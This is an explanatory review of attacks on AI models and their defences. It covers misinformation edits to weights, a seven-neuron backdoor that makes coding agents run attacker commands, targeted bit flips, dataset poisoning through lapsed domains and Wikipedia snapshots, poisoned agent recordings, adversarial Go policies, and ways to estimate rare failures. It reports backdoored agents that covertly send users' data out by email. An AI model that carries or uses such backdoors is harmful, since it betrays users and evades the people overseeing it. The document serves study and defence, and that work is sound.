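| Perplexity on general text | 7.82 | 7.82 |

The 79.8% in the third row is how often the edited model's text was closer in meaning to the false statement than the original model's text was. Random changes in wording would give about 50%, so the result shows that the error often spread, but not that the model repeated it four times out of five.

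A harder test in the published study supports the same conclusion. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each related to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and edited them into Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The edited model's answers differed from the original's 36.0% of the time, and some of those new answers may not have been the ones an attacker would want.

The edits also had side effects. After Han and colleagues made a model associate aspirin with treating cancer, words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" appeared more often in its text. Perplexity is averaged over a large amount of text, so it doesn't pick up this kind of shift. Standard test scores may not help much either. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), injecting misinformation with ROME lowered Llama 3's scores on four general tests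 by at most 1.3 percentage points.

Han and colleagues caution that their statements may not represent real medical questions and that the results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion weights.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported a much smaller edit, called Lazarus, that changes what an AI agent does (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *Lazare, veni foras*). Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which contribute so little that switching them off barely affects the model's predictions. After the edit, a few of these neurons stay almost inactive on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears, each one forces the model to write one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons. As in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the command can be short because it can download and run a longer program. An AI coding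 agent, Claude Code, came up with the central idea in February 2026.

Zeng and colleagues tested the edit on three open models with 8 to 31 billion weights. In the main tests, the command only printed a harmless marker. The trigger was either in the user's request or in text the agent came across while working. The table gives results for the second kind of trigger on two of the models.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used to fit the edit | Success rate |
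|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

These rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers gave the model the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether it predicted the next one. Writing the whole command unaided could be harder, but The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that Nemotron produced the full command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it generated text freely.

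The command never appeared in the recorded sessions without the trigger. For Nemotron, the test with the second kind of trigger included 2,169 such sessions, too few to rule out a true rate of up to about 0.14%. In one setup with free generation, the command did appear in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. At that rate, an agent would issue the command about 14 times in 10,000 ordinary sessions, and someone might well notice.

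Ordinary performance changed little. The original Qwen model solved 61.7% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition on a single try, and the two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On a test of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, a customer who has only the edited model can't tell that the original was slightly better.

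The attack has a practical weakness, because each agent program accepts commands only in its own format. Zeng and colleagues fitted one edit to many formats. It produced a complete, correctly formatted command 26% and 75% of the time in two agent programs used for fitting, and 40% of the time in a program whose format was new to it. An attacker who doesn't know which program the victim uses is therefore less likely to succeed than the main results suggest. Zeng and colleagues also say that establishing whether the results extend to complete attacks requires further tests in which triggered agents act freely.

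### Faults in memory

An attacker may also be able to change the weights without touching the model file. A running model keeps its weights in memory as bits, and a program can sometimes flip bits in some memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones. Depending on the bit, one flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into −0.5 or into a number with 39 digits. Earlier attacks on language models mostly caused general damage, but Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, used 3 to 14 flips to make three models give chosen wrong answers to two questions, one of them about the world's highest mountain. One altered model, Qwen3-8B, still scored 81% on school mathematics but only 48% on a trivia test. The same model scored 68% on that test when attacked with an earlier, untargeted method, so the targeted flips probably damaged other factual answers too. The attacker needs full knowledge of the weights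 and a program running on the same machine as the model. Memory makers have added protections, but researchers have found ways around several of them.

### How editing compares with poisoning

| | Poisoned training data | Edited weights | Flipped bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get examples into the training data | Write access to the model file | A program on the machine that runs the model |
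| When it happens | Before or during training | After training | While the model is running |
| Control over the result | Indirect, through training | Direct | Direct, but only through bits that the attacker can flip |
| What it leaves behind | Bad examples in the data | A changed file, often with unusual weights | Nothing in the file |

Poisoning a model requires much less access than editing it. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* tried both methods on a medical model. It assumes that an editor has the model's design and weights, while a poisoner only has to put false text where the developer will collect it.

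Editing gives the attacker more control in return. An editor can test the altered model and try again before anyone else uses it, whereas someone who poisons public web pages may never get to test the result. Han and colleagues found that their edit produced the false statement more reliably than fine-tuning on it did, and disturbed unrelated answers less. The gap looks even larger for agents. In Hu and colleagues' poisoning experiment, a rare trigger string set off the attacker's command in 1.8% of single tries in the largest model, compared with about 99% for the seven edited neurons in Nemotron. The models and commands differed, so the comparison is rough.

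An edit's precision can also reveal it. The new answer has to be unusually strong in a small part of the weights to override everything else the model has learned. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recovered the inserted answer from the edited weights alone, without knowing the question, for more than 99% of ROME edits in GPT2-XL and 91% in the newer Qwen2.5. Their method first has to be trained on hundreds of known edits, and it requires knowing which part of the model to examine.

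Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own attack that doesn't need a clean copy of the model. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models came from the same attack on the same three base models, so the detector might miss other kinds of edits. If one model in a collection of 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector with this error rate would probably flag it, but would also wrongly flag about 97 clean ones.

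Two general-purpose AI models, given two hours per file, did worse. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models but gave no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also cleared 41% of the edited ones.

### What a file check can show

Han and colleagues suggest comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing even one weight changes the hash. If the bank downloads a model and its hash matches the one the developer published, the bank can be confident that nobody altered the file in between. This check would catch a Lazarus edit made after publication.

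A matching hash doesn't show that the developer's file is clean. If an employee edited the weights before the developer calculated the hash, or if the training data was poisoned, the bank's copy will match and still have the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues make the same point about digital signatures, which identify who signed a model and reveal later changes but don't show that the model is safe.

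A hash mismatch is also hard to interpret, because many people use models that someone has fine-tuned or compressed for legitimate reasons, and any such change produces a new hash. Comparing the weights with those of the original is more informative. According to Zeng and colleagues, fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, while their backdoor changes a few groups of weights by a lot. However, the comparison requires a trustworthy original, and an attacker could try to make smaller changes to more weights.

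A file check can't detect bits that flip in memory, because the file on disk stays the same. To catch them, the bank would have to keep checking the weights in memory while the model runs.

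## How can an attacker make a rare, high-risk event more likely?

Suppose an AI agent with access to the bank's accounts pays a stranger once in a million requests. This payment is the high-risk event $E$, and its probability $p$ in ordinary use is 0.000001. The attacker needs only one such payment, from any request.

If every attempt has the same probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that none of $n$ attempts causes $E$ is $(1-p)^n$. The probability of at least one event is therefore:

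$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a million attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one payment. If the attacker finds an input on which $p$ is 1%, 100 attempts give about the same chance. In both cases the expected number of payments, $np$, is one. Tripling the number of attempts raises the chance to about 95%.

### Three levers

The attacker can make more attempts, choose inputs on which $E$ is more likely, or alter the model. This table compares the three methods using invented figures.

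| What the attacker does | Probability per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Makes more attempts | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% |
| Alters the model | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% |
| Chooses a better input | 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |

An attacker can also combine these methods. If an input has a 1% chance of causing the event, an attacker who can try it 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first alters the model and then picks inputs that contain the trigger.

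More attempts help only if something changes between them. A model without randomness always gives the same answer to the same input, so the attacker has to vary the input. Even with a random model, the average probability of $E$ doesn't determine how much repeating a request helps. Suppose that average is 1% over all requests. If every request has a 1% chance of causing $E$, repeating any one of them 100 times gives a 63% chance of success. But if one request in a hundred always causes $E$ and the rest never do, repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times still gives only a 1% chance, while trying 100 different requests gives 63%. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues measured over 32 tries showed some of this variation between requests.

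When requests differ, each has its own probability $p_i$, and the formula becomes:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. If the bank's agent handles a million ordinary requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing the event, and 100 hostile ones, each with a 1% chance, the aggregate risk is about 87%. The 100 hostile requests contribute as much to that risk as the million ordinary ones.

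### Searching for inputs that fail

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early study, measured how much faster a search can find failures than random testing can. It tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who picked starting positions at random would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, more than the whole training run.

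A search has almost nothing to learn from when failures are this rare. Uesato and colleagues therefore took records from earlier in training, when the agents still failed often, and used them to train a second network that predicts the chance of failure from the starting conditions. The search then drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

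| Agent | Episodes to find a failure at random (median) | Episodes with the search (median) | Median saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The search relies on the finished agent failing in situations that were also hard for its earlier versions. A simpler search, which reran the exact situations that had caused failures during training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle those situations but still fell in others.

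Uesato and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knew the true failure probability of every starting condition would do best to repeat the one most likely to cause failure until the agent failed. Their search was limited to starting conditions that might arise in ordinary operation, but a real attacker may be able to create stranger ones.

Finding one failure is much easier than measuring how often failures happen. For the humanoid, the search needed 33 episodes to find a fall, but about 15,000 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability. Random testing needed 510,000 episodes for the same estimate. An attacker therefore needs far fewer episodes than an evaluator, who has to account for all the ways the agent can fail.

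### Beating a superhuman Go program

In a board game, the opponent's moves are the program's inputs, so an opponent can search for moves that make the program fail. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

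The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was set to play well above the level of the best human players. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture.

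Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Ordinary games therefore gave little warning of a failure that an attacker could cause almost every time. The attack didn't depend on the adversary's computing power, since one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their online games.

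Letting KataGo search longer reduced the risk, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

### What the defences achieved

Before the ring attack, an adversary had tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. With a fixed rule against early passing, KataGo beat that adversary in all 1,000 test games. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program, and it learned the ring attack, which worked despite the rule.

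KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained program. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the same attack and won 47% of games against a version of the program that searched far more deeply.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including this one with more than twice as much training on such positions. An adapted adversary raised its win rate against the retrained KataGo from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence. They also found a new weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the adversary uses them to revive one of its own dead groups.

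For their next defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the defence, still beat it 90% of the time. Another, trained with 5% as much compute, won 81% of games, but only 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions. The defence therefore made some attacks much harder, at least for an attacker with little compute.

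Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, which analyses the board in small local patches. They built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adapted adversary beat it in 78% of games, so the local design can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets little training on positions that neither side would create.

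These results don't rule out a robust Go program. Stopping any fixed attack took little computing power, and Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defence in their arms race. Go should be an easier case than most, since its rules limit what an attacker can do and a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring.

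### What does "one in a million" refer to?

An evaluator who reports that $E$ has a probability of one in a million has to say what varies from one attempt to the next. Three different quantities go by the same name:

| What varies | What stays fixed | What the probability measures |
|---|---|---|
| The input | The model, which answers without randomness | The share of inputs from a given source that cause $E$ |
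| The model's random choices | The input | How often this one input causes $E$ |
| The user, who may be hostile | The model and the share of hostile users | How often $E$ happens across all requests |

The last of these mixes two groups. If a share $h$ of requests is hostile, and $E$ has probability $p_0$ on an ordinary request and $p_1$ on a hostile one, the overall probability is:

$$(1-h)\,p_0 + h\,p_1$$

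Suppose the event has probability $p_0$ of one in a million on an ordinary request and $p_1$ of 1% on a hostile one. If one request in a thousand is hostile, the overall probability is about 11 in a million, and hostile users cause about ten of every 11 events. If one request in a hundred is hostile, the overall probability rises to about 101 in a million.

Plain sampling is too slow for very rare events, whichever quantity an evaluator wants. For an event with probability $p$, the typical relative error after $n$ samples is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. An evaluator would therefore need about 100 billion samples to estimate the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%. The methods below are meant to need far fewer.

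### Forecasting from the worst queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send millions. Jones and colleagues try to use the test queries to predict the worst of the later ones. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This gives much more information than a single answer, which will usually look safe whether the query produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts or once in a billion.

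They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow regularly with the number of queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000. The worst query would then cause the behaviour 0.2% and 1.7% of the time, respectively, although no query in the original test exceeded 0.01%. The actual method fits this pattern to the ten most failure-prone queries in the test.

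Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

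In most of these tests, the behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A model can phrase the same information in many other ways, so the true risk is higher. A smaller test that sampled full answers and looked for a keyword also gave fairly accurate forecasts. The predictions covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and a forecast for billions of queries would have to assume the pattern continues.

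### Importance sampling over inputs

Importance sampling deliberately makes a rare event common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one request in 100,000 mentions an overseas trust, and the bank's agent pays a stranger on 10% of those requests and on no others. The true probability of such a payment is one in a million per request. An evaluator sampling ordinary requests would need 50 million to see about 50 payments.

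Instead, the evaluator draws 1,000 requests and makes half of them mention a trust. About 50 of these lead to a payment. Requests that mention a trust are now 50,000 times as common as in ordinary use, so each payment counts as only 1/50,000 of an event. The estimate is 50/50,000/1,000, or one in a million, as it should be. In general, with $P(x)$ as the ordinary probability of an input and $Q(x)$ as its probability in the evaluator's sample, the estimate is:

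$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ causes } E\}$$

The method can fail badly if the evaluator doesn't know every cause. Suppose requests that mention a yacht are just as rare and just as risky. The true probability is then two in a million, but a sample of 1,000 will almost never include a yacht request that leads to a payment, so the estimate will nearly always be about half the true value. In about one in 2,000 such samples, one will appear and raise the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The estimates are correct on average, but that is little help to an evaluator who has only one.

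*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a small language model, with one to four layers, would output a particular next token. The true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The models always chose the most likely next token, so only the input varied. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times. To check the estimates, Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input.

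The two versions of importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The version that adjusted each input token separately did better on the smaller models, and the version that took account of combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones. A rival approach recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from that. It was less accurate, but it has an advantage in principle because it doesn't need to find inputs that cause the event. If a model scrambled its input the way a cryptographic hash does, no search could find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output would be easy to calculate.

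Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that a search over inputs often finds no example of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone evaluating a real model wouldn't know. Estimates based on the model's internal activity avoid zeros but tend to be too high. Parulekar and Liu argue that the better method depends on the purpose. An estimate that errs on the high side may suit someone checking for catastrophic failures but not someone who has to investigate every warning.

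All of this work used inputs made of independently drawn tokens, which are much simpler than real requests. The events were single tokens, and as Wu and Hilton say, a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out.

### Importance sampling over outputs

Most chatbots and agents choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed a million times and then cause a disaster. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate this risk for one fixed input. They train a copy of the model to cause the disaster much more often, sample answers from the copy, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

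An attacker can also alter a model, but needs only one way to cause the event. The evaluator's copy has to make every way of causing it more common by a similar factor, or the estimate will go wrong as it did with the yachts. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy during training for moving too far from the original, and adjust the penalty as training proceeds.

They tested the method on more than 300 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). In most of these events, a chosen token appeared somewhere in a short text. For such events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the copy. For a one-in-a-billion event to appear reliably in a few hundred samples, the copy has to make it more than a million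 times as common.

Even with an 800-fold gain, the estimates have a wide margin of error. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, on average 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within about a factor of 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not to compare two models with similar risks.

Yang and colleagues chose these events because they could calculate the true probabilities another way. Nobody can yet do that for an event like an agent deleting a customer's database. They contrast their work with a method by Angell and colleagues, which measured harmful answers directly but only at probabilities of around one in 10,000, with a gain of 10 to 20 times. So far, evaluators have had to choose between realistic events and very rare ones. If the altered copy misses some of the ways an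 event can happen, the estimate will usually be too low, and this may not be visible in the samples.

### Adding hostile users

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a safety violation across a population of users, a stated share of whom are hostile. It works in stages so that no single stage needs a huge sample. If each stage keeps the riskiest 10% of the previous one, five stages reach a one-in-100,000 event. It ranks conversations by risk using the internal activity of Llama Guard 3, a model that judges whether a conversation breaks safety rules.

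When at least one user in a thousand was hostile, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction, which limits the precision of this comparison. The method also needs labelled examples to convert its risk scores into actual violations. For a different style of attack, the error was 2.93%, but only after the researchers refitted this conversion to the new style. Defenders couldn't do this for a style an attacker had just invented, because they would have no labelled examples of it.

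### Which estimates survive an attacker who adapts?

Wang, Dong and colleagues' estimate depends on the share of hostile users and on their methods, and an attacker can change either. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and they say that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model, which their forecasts don't cover. Wu and Hilton's probabilities also apply to only one source of inputs. If trusts and yachts each appear in one request in 100,000, the bank's risk is two in a million, but an attacker who discovers the pattern can mention a trust in every request and succeed 10% of the time.

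Yang and colleagues' estimate is more useful for assessing repeated attempts because it applies to a fixed input. An evaluator can use it as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^n$ to find the risk from someone who sends that input $n$ times. A reworded request needs its own estimate. None of the four methods covers an attacker who alters the model after the test, because each describes only the weights the evaluator examined.

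When an attacker can choose the input, the relevant risk is the highest probability of the event on any input the attacker can reach. A search can establish a lower limit on this risk. For example, if someone finds a request that works 1% of the time, the risk from an attacker who knows about it is at least 1% per attempt. A search that finds nothing doesn't give an upper limit, and neither does a good score on a test set, which bounds only the average risk on inputs like those in the test.

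*AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that tests AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email. If a developer trains a detector to recognise the benchmark's attacks, the benchmark searches again for wordings that get past the new detector. It measures what an adaptive attacker can achieve, not how often attacks will happen.

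The defences that held up best in this test, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the details of an action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. The bank could do the same by requiring every payment's account number to come from its own list of approved payees. An email could still mislead the agent, but it couldn't make the agent pay an account that isn't on the list, however it was worded.

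## Could an attacker reach the data or the weights, and has it happened?

Most research on poisoning assumes that the poison is already in the training data and measures its effect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had taken this approach, and they asked whether an outsider could get the poison in in the first place.

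### Who can alter what

A model's supply chain is everything that goes into it before someone uses it. Suppose the bank wants an agent to handle payments. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The developer pretrained it on text from the public web. A contractor fine-tunes it on shared datasets and on recordings of other agents at work, and the bank connects it to the accounts with ready-made software.

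| Part of the chain | Who could alter it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a wiki | The developer may not collect the page, or may filter it out |
| Shared datasets made of web links | Whoever owns the linked sites at the time of download | Hashes, if the person downloading checks them |
| The contractor's data and training | The contractor's staff, or someone who breaks into its systems | Access controls and tests of the result |
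| Agent recordings | Anyone who supplies recordings, or controls a page that the recording agent visits | Screening of the recordings |
| Downloaded weights | The publisher, or someone who reposts an altered copy | Hashes and signatures, which reveal only later changes |
| Software around the model | Anyone who can get a release published under a trusted name | Ordinary software security |

Anyone can publish a web page, but its author can't be sure that a developer will train on it. A contractor's employee knows which data the model will see and may be able to test the result, but there are far fewer of these employees, and the bank knows who they are.

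ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* compares these risks with SolarWinds and XZ Utils, where attackers tampered with software that many organisations trusted. Engineers can read code, but most users treat huge datasets and pretrained weights as black boxes. Banerjee, who writes on AI policy, says poisoned examples may also leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

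### Old web addresses for sale

A large image dataset is often a list of web addresses with captions. Storing the images would cost too much and raise copyright and privacy problems, so everyone who uses the dataset downloads them from the listed addresses. Some site owners let their domain names lapse. Anyone who buys a lapsed name can choose which images appear at the old addresses, and people who download the dataset later get the new images with the old captions.

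Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections with hundreds of millions of images each, by buying lapsed domains for $60. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. Older collections had a larger share of their images on lapsed domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.29% for a LAION collection from 2022. New collections were also exposed on release. COYO-700M had taken almost a year to assemble, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were on domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

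The attack can do harm only if people still download these datasets. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned an error message instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, since they ignored anyone who requested less than 90% of the images on their domains.

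They also used a private copy of LAION-400M to measure what such an attacker could achieve with $1,000 and no special access. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the collection, left the captions alone and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave the target image the chosen wrong label 60% of the time, though this figure is rough because the test used only ten chosen labels. A second test, which aimed to make a safety filter classify a particular picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

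Volunteers often remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but developers usually train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia published twice a month. A false statement that is on a page when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of editing records that an attacker with good timing could get false text into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

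The researchers made no edits, and their estimate doesn't account for the blocks and limits on editing speed that would stop anyone who tried to vandalise hundreds of thousands of pages. But an attacker who wants a model to give a false answer about one company needs to edit only a few pages, and could try again at the next snapshot.

### What the dataset keepers changed

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include a hash for each image. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to discard any image whose hash has changed. Turning it on fully protects users against swapped images.

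The check also discards much harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the rest. A strict check would reject about 62% of the images still available, which gives a developer who wants as much data as possible a reason to skip it. A hash that tolerates small changes wouldn't help much, because an attacker can design a picture to match it.

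The ways people publish and download datasets changed less than the datasets themselves. Three large datasets that appeared in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first released their findings, had no hashes. Two of the older face datasets had hashes, but nearly all the programs people used to download those datasets ignored the hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. They estimate that lengthening the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Neither remedy suits Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages used to train language models, because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare with.

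### Recordings of agents at work

Developers now train many agents on recordings of a stronger agent, called the teacher, as it browses websites or uses software tools. This is cheaper than paying people to demonstrate the work, but anything the teacher encounters can end up in the training data.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks by a supplier who adds poisoned recordings to a dataset and by a publisher who releases a model with a backdoor already in it. They also introduced an attack that needs no access to the dataset or the model. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output, a teacher agent follows them while being recorded, and the developer unknowingly trains a new agent on the recording. An ordinary prompt injection affects one session, but with this attack the new agent learns to repeat the harmful action whenever it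 sees the trigger, even on pages with no hidden instructions.

The harmful action was sending a user's confidential information to the attacker's server. Boisvert and colleagues tested open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on customer-service tasks and web browsing. All three routes worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make an agent leak the information more than 80% of the time. The agents still did their ordinary tasks well. Four guardrail models, which screen text or actions for signs of harm, failed to stop the attack, as did one defence that examines the weights.

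Some test conditions favored the attacker. In the tests with hidden instructions, 200 of 4,000 customer-service recordings and 1,242 of 54,000 browsing recordings contained the harmful action. Someone with a single web page would affect a much smaller share, and Boisvert and colleagues' own example is an attacker who controls a large pool of sites. In the test of ready-made backdoors, a quarter or half of the data used to plant the backdoor was poisoned. The attacker also has to know which commands the agent program accepts, although for many programs this information is public.

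Coding agents are an obvious target because they routinely run commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* (12 November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead such an agent to run an attacker's code. Hu and colleagues had already planted a backdoor of this kind through pretraining data. Researchers have therefore demonstrated the same kind of harm from several points in a model's development, and a developer who secures only one of them still has to worry about the others.

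### Models that anyone can alter and repost

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, showed in July 2026 how cheaply one person can alter an open-weight model. She spent less than $100 and about an hour, according to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab.

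Paxton-Fear first made a harmless change to the model's coding style. The model kept the new style even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The flaw also appeared in answers to new requests and in subjects the examples hadn't covered. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

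Antipov calls the result a backdoor but describes no trigger, so the model may have written unsafe code much of the time. A company that scans its code for known flaws would have a fair chance of noticing that. The report also gives no success rate. The demonstration does show that altering a model costs very little. To harm anyone, an attacker would still have to persuade people to download the altered copy, which the $100 doesn't cover.

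A demonstration by David Kaplan, who leads AI security at Origin, comes closer to a targeted attack. Antipov reports that when Kaplan's model worked on drug development, it stole data by sending it out through an email tool without warning the user. The subject of the work was the trigger, similar to the natural triggers in Hu and colleagues' experiment. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a trigger that depends on which software project a file belongs to. An attacker could use such a trigger to harm one organisation while the model behaves normally for everyone else.

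*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses companies that run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers to keep their data away from foreign servers. This stops an outside provider from reading the data, but a hostile model running as an agent could still send the data out through a tool such as email.

Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) recalls an older version of the problem. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it built, including new versions of itself. Nobody could find the backdoor by reading the compiler's source code. Similarly, a company may fine-tune a model that someone else had already fine-tuned from a third party's weights, and Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor can survive this repeated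 fine-tuning.

### What has happened outside research

Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had bought lapsed domains to poison two image datasets and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements. None of this work reports a confirmed case of targeted pretraining poisoning in a major model.

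That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Semgrep also says that nobody can reliably detect such backdoors, so an attack could succeed without anyone knowing. The search for bought domains was more informative because it looked for traces that an attack would leave in the data, but it covered only one of the routes an attacker could use.

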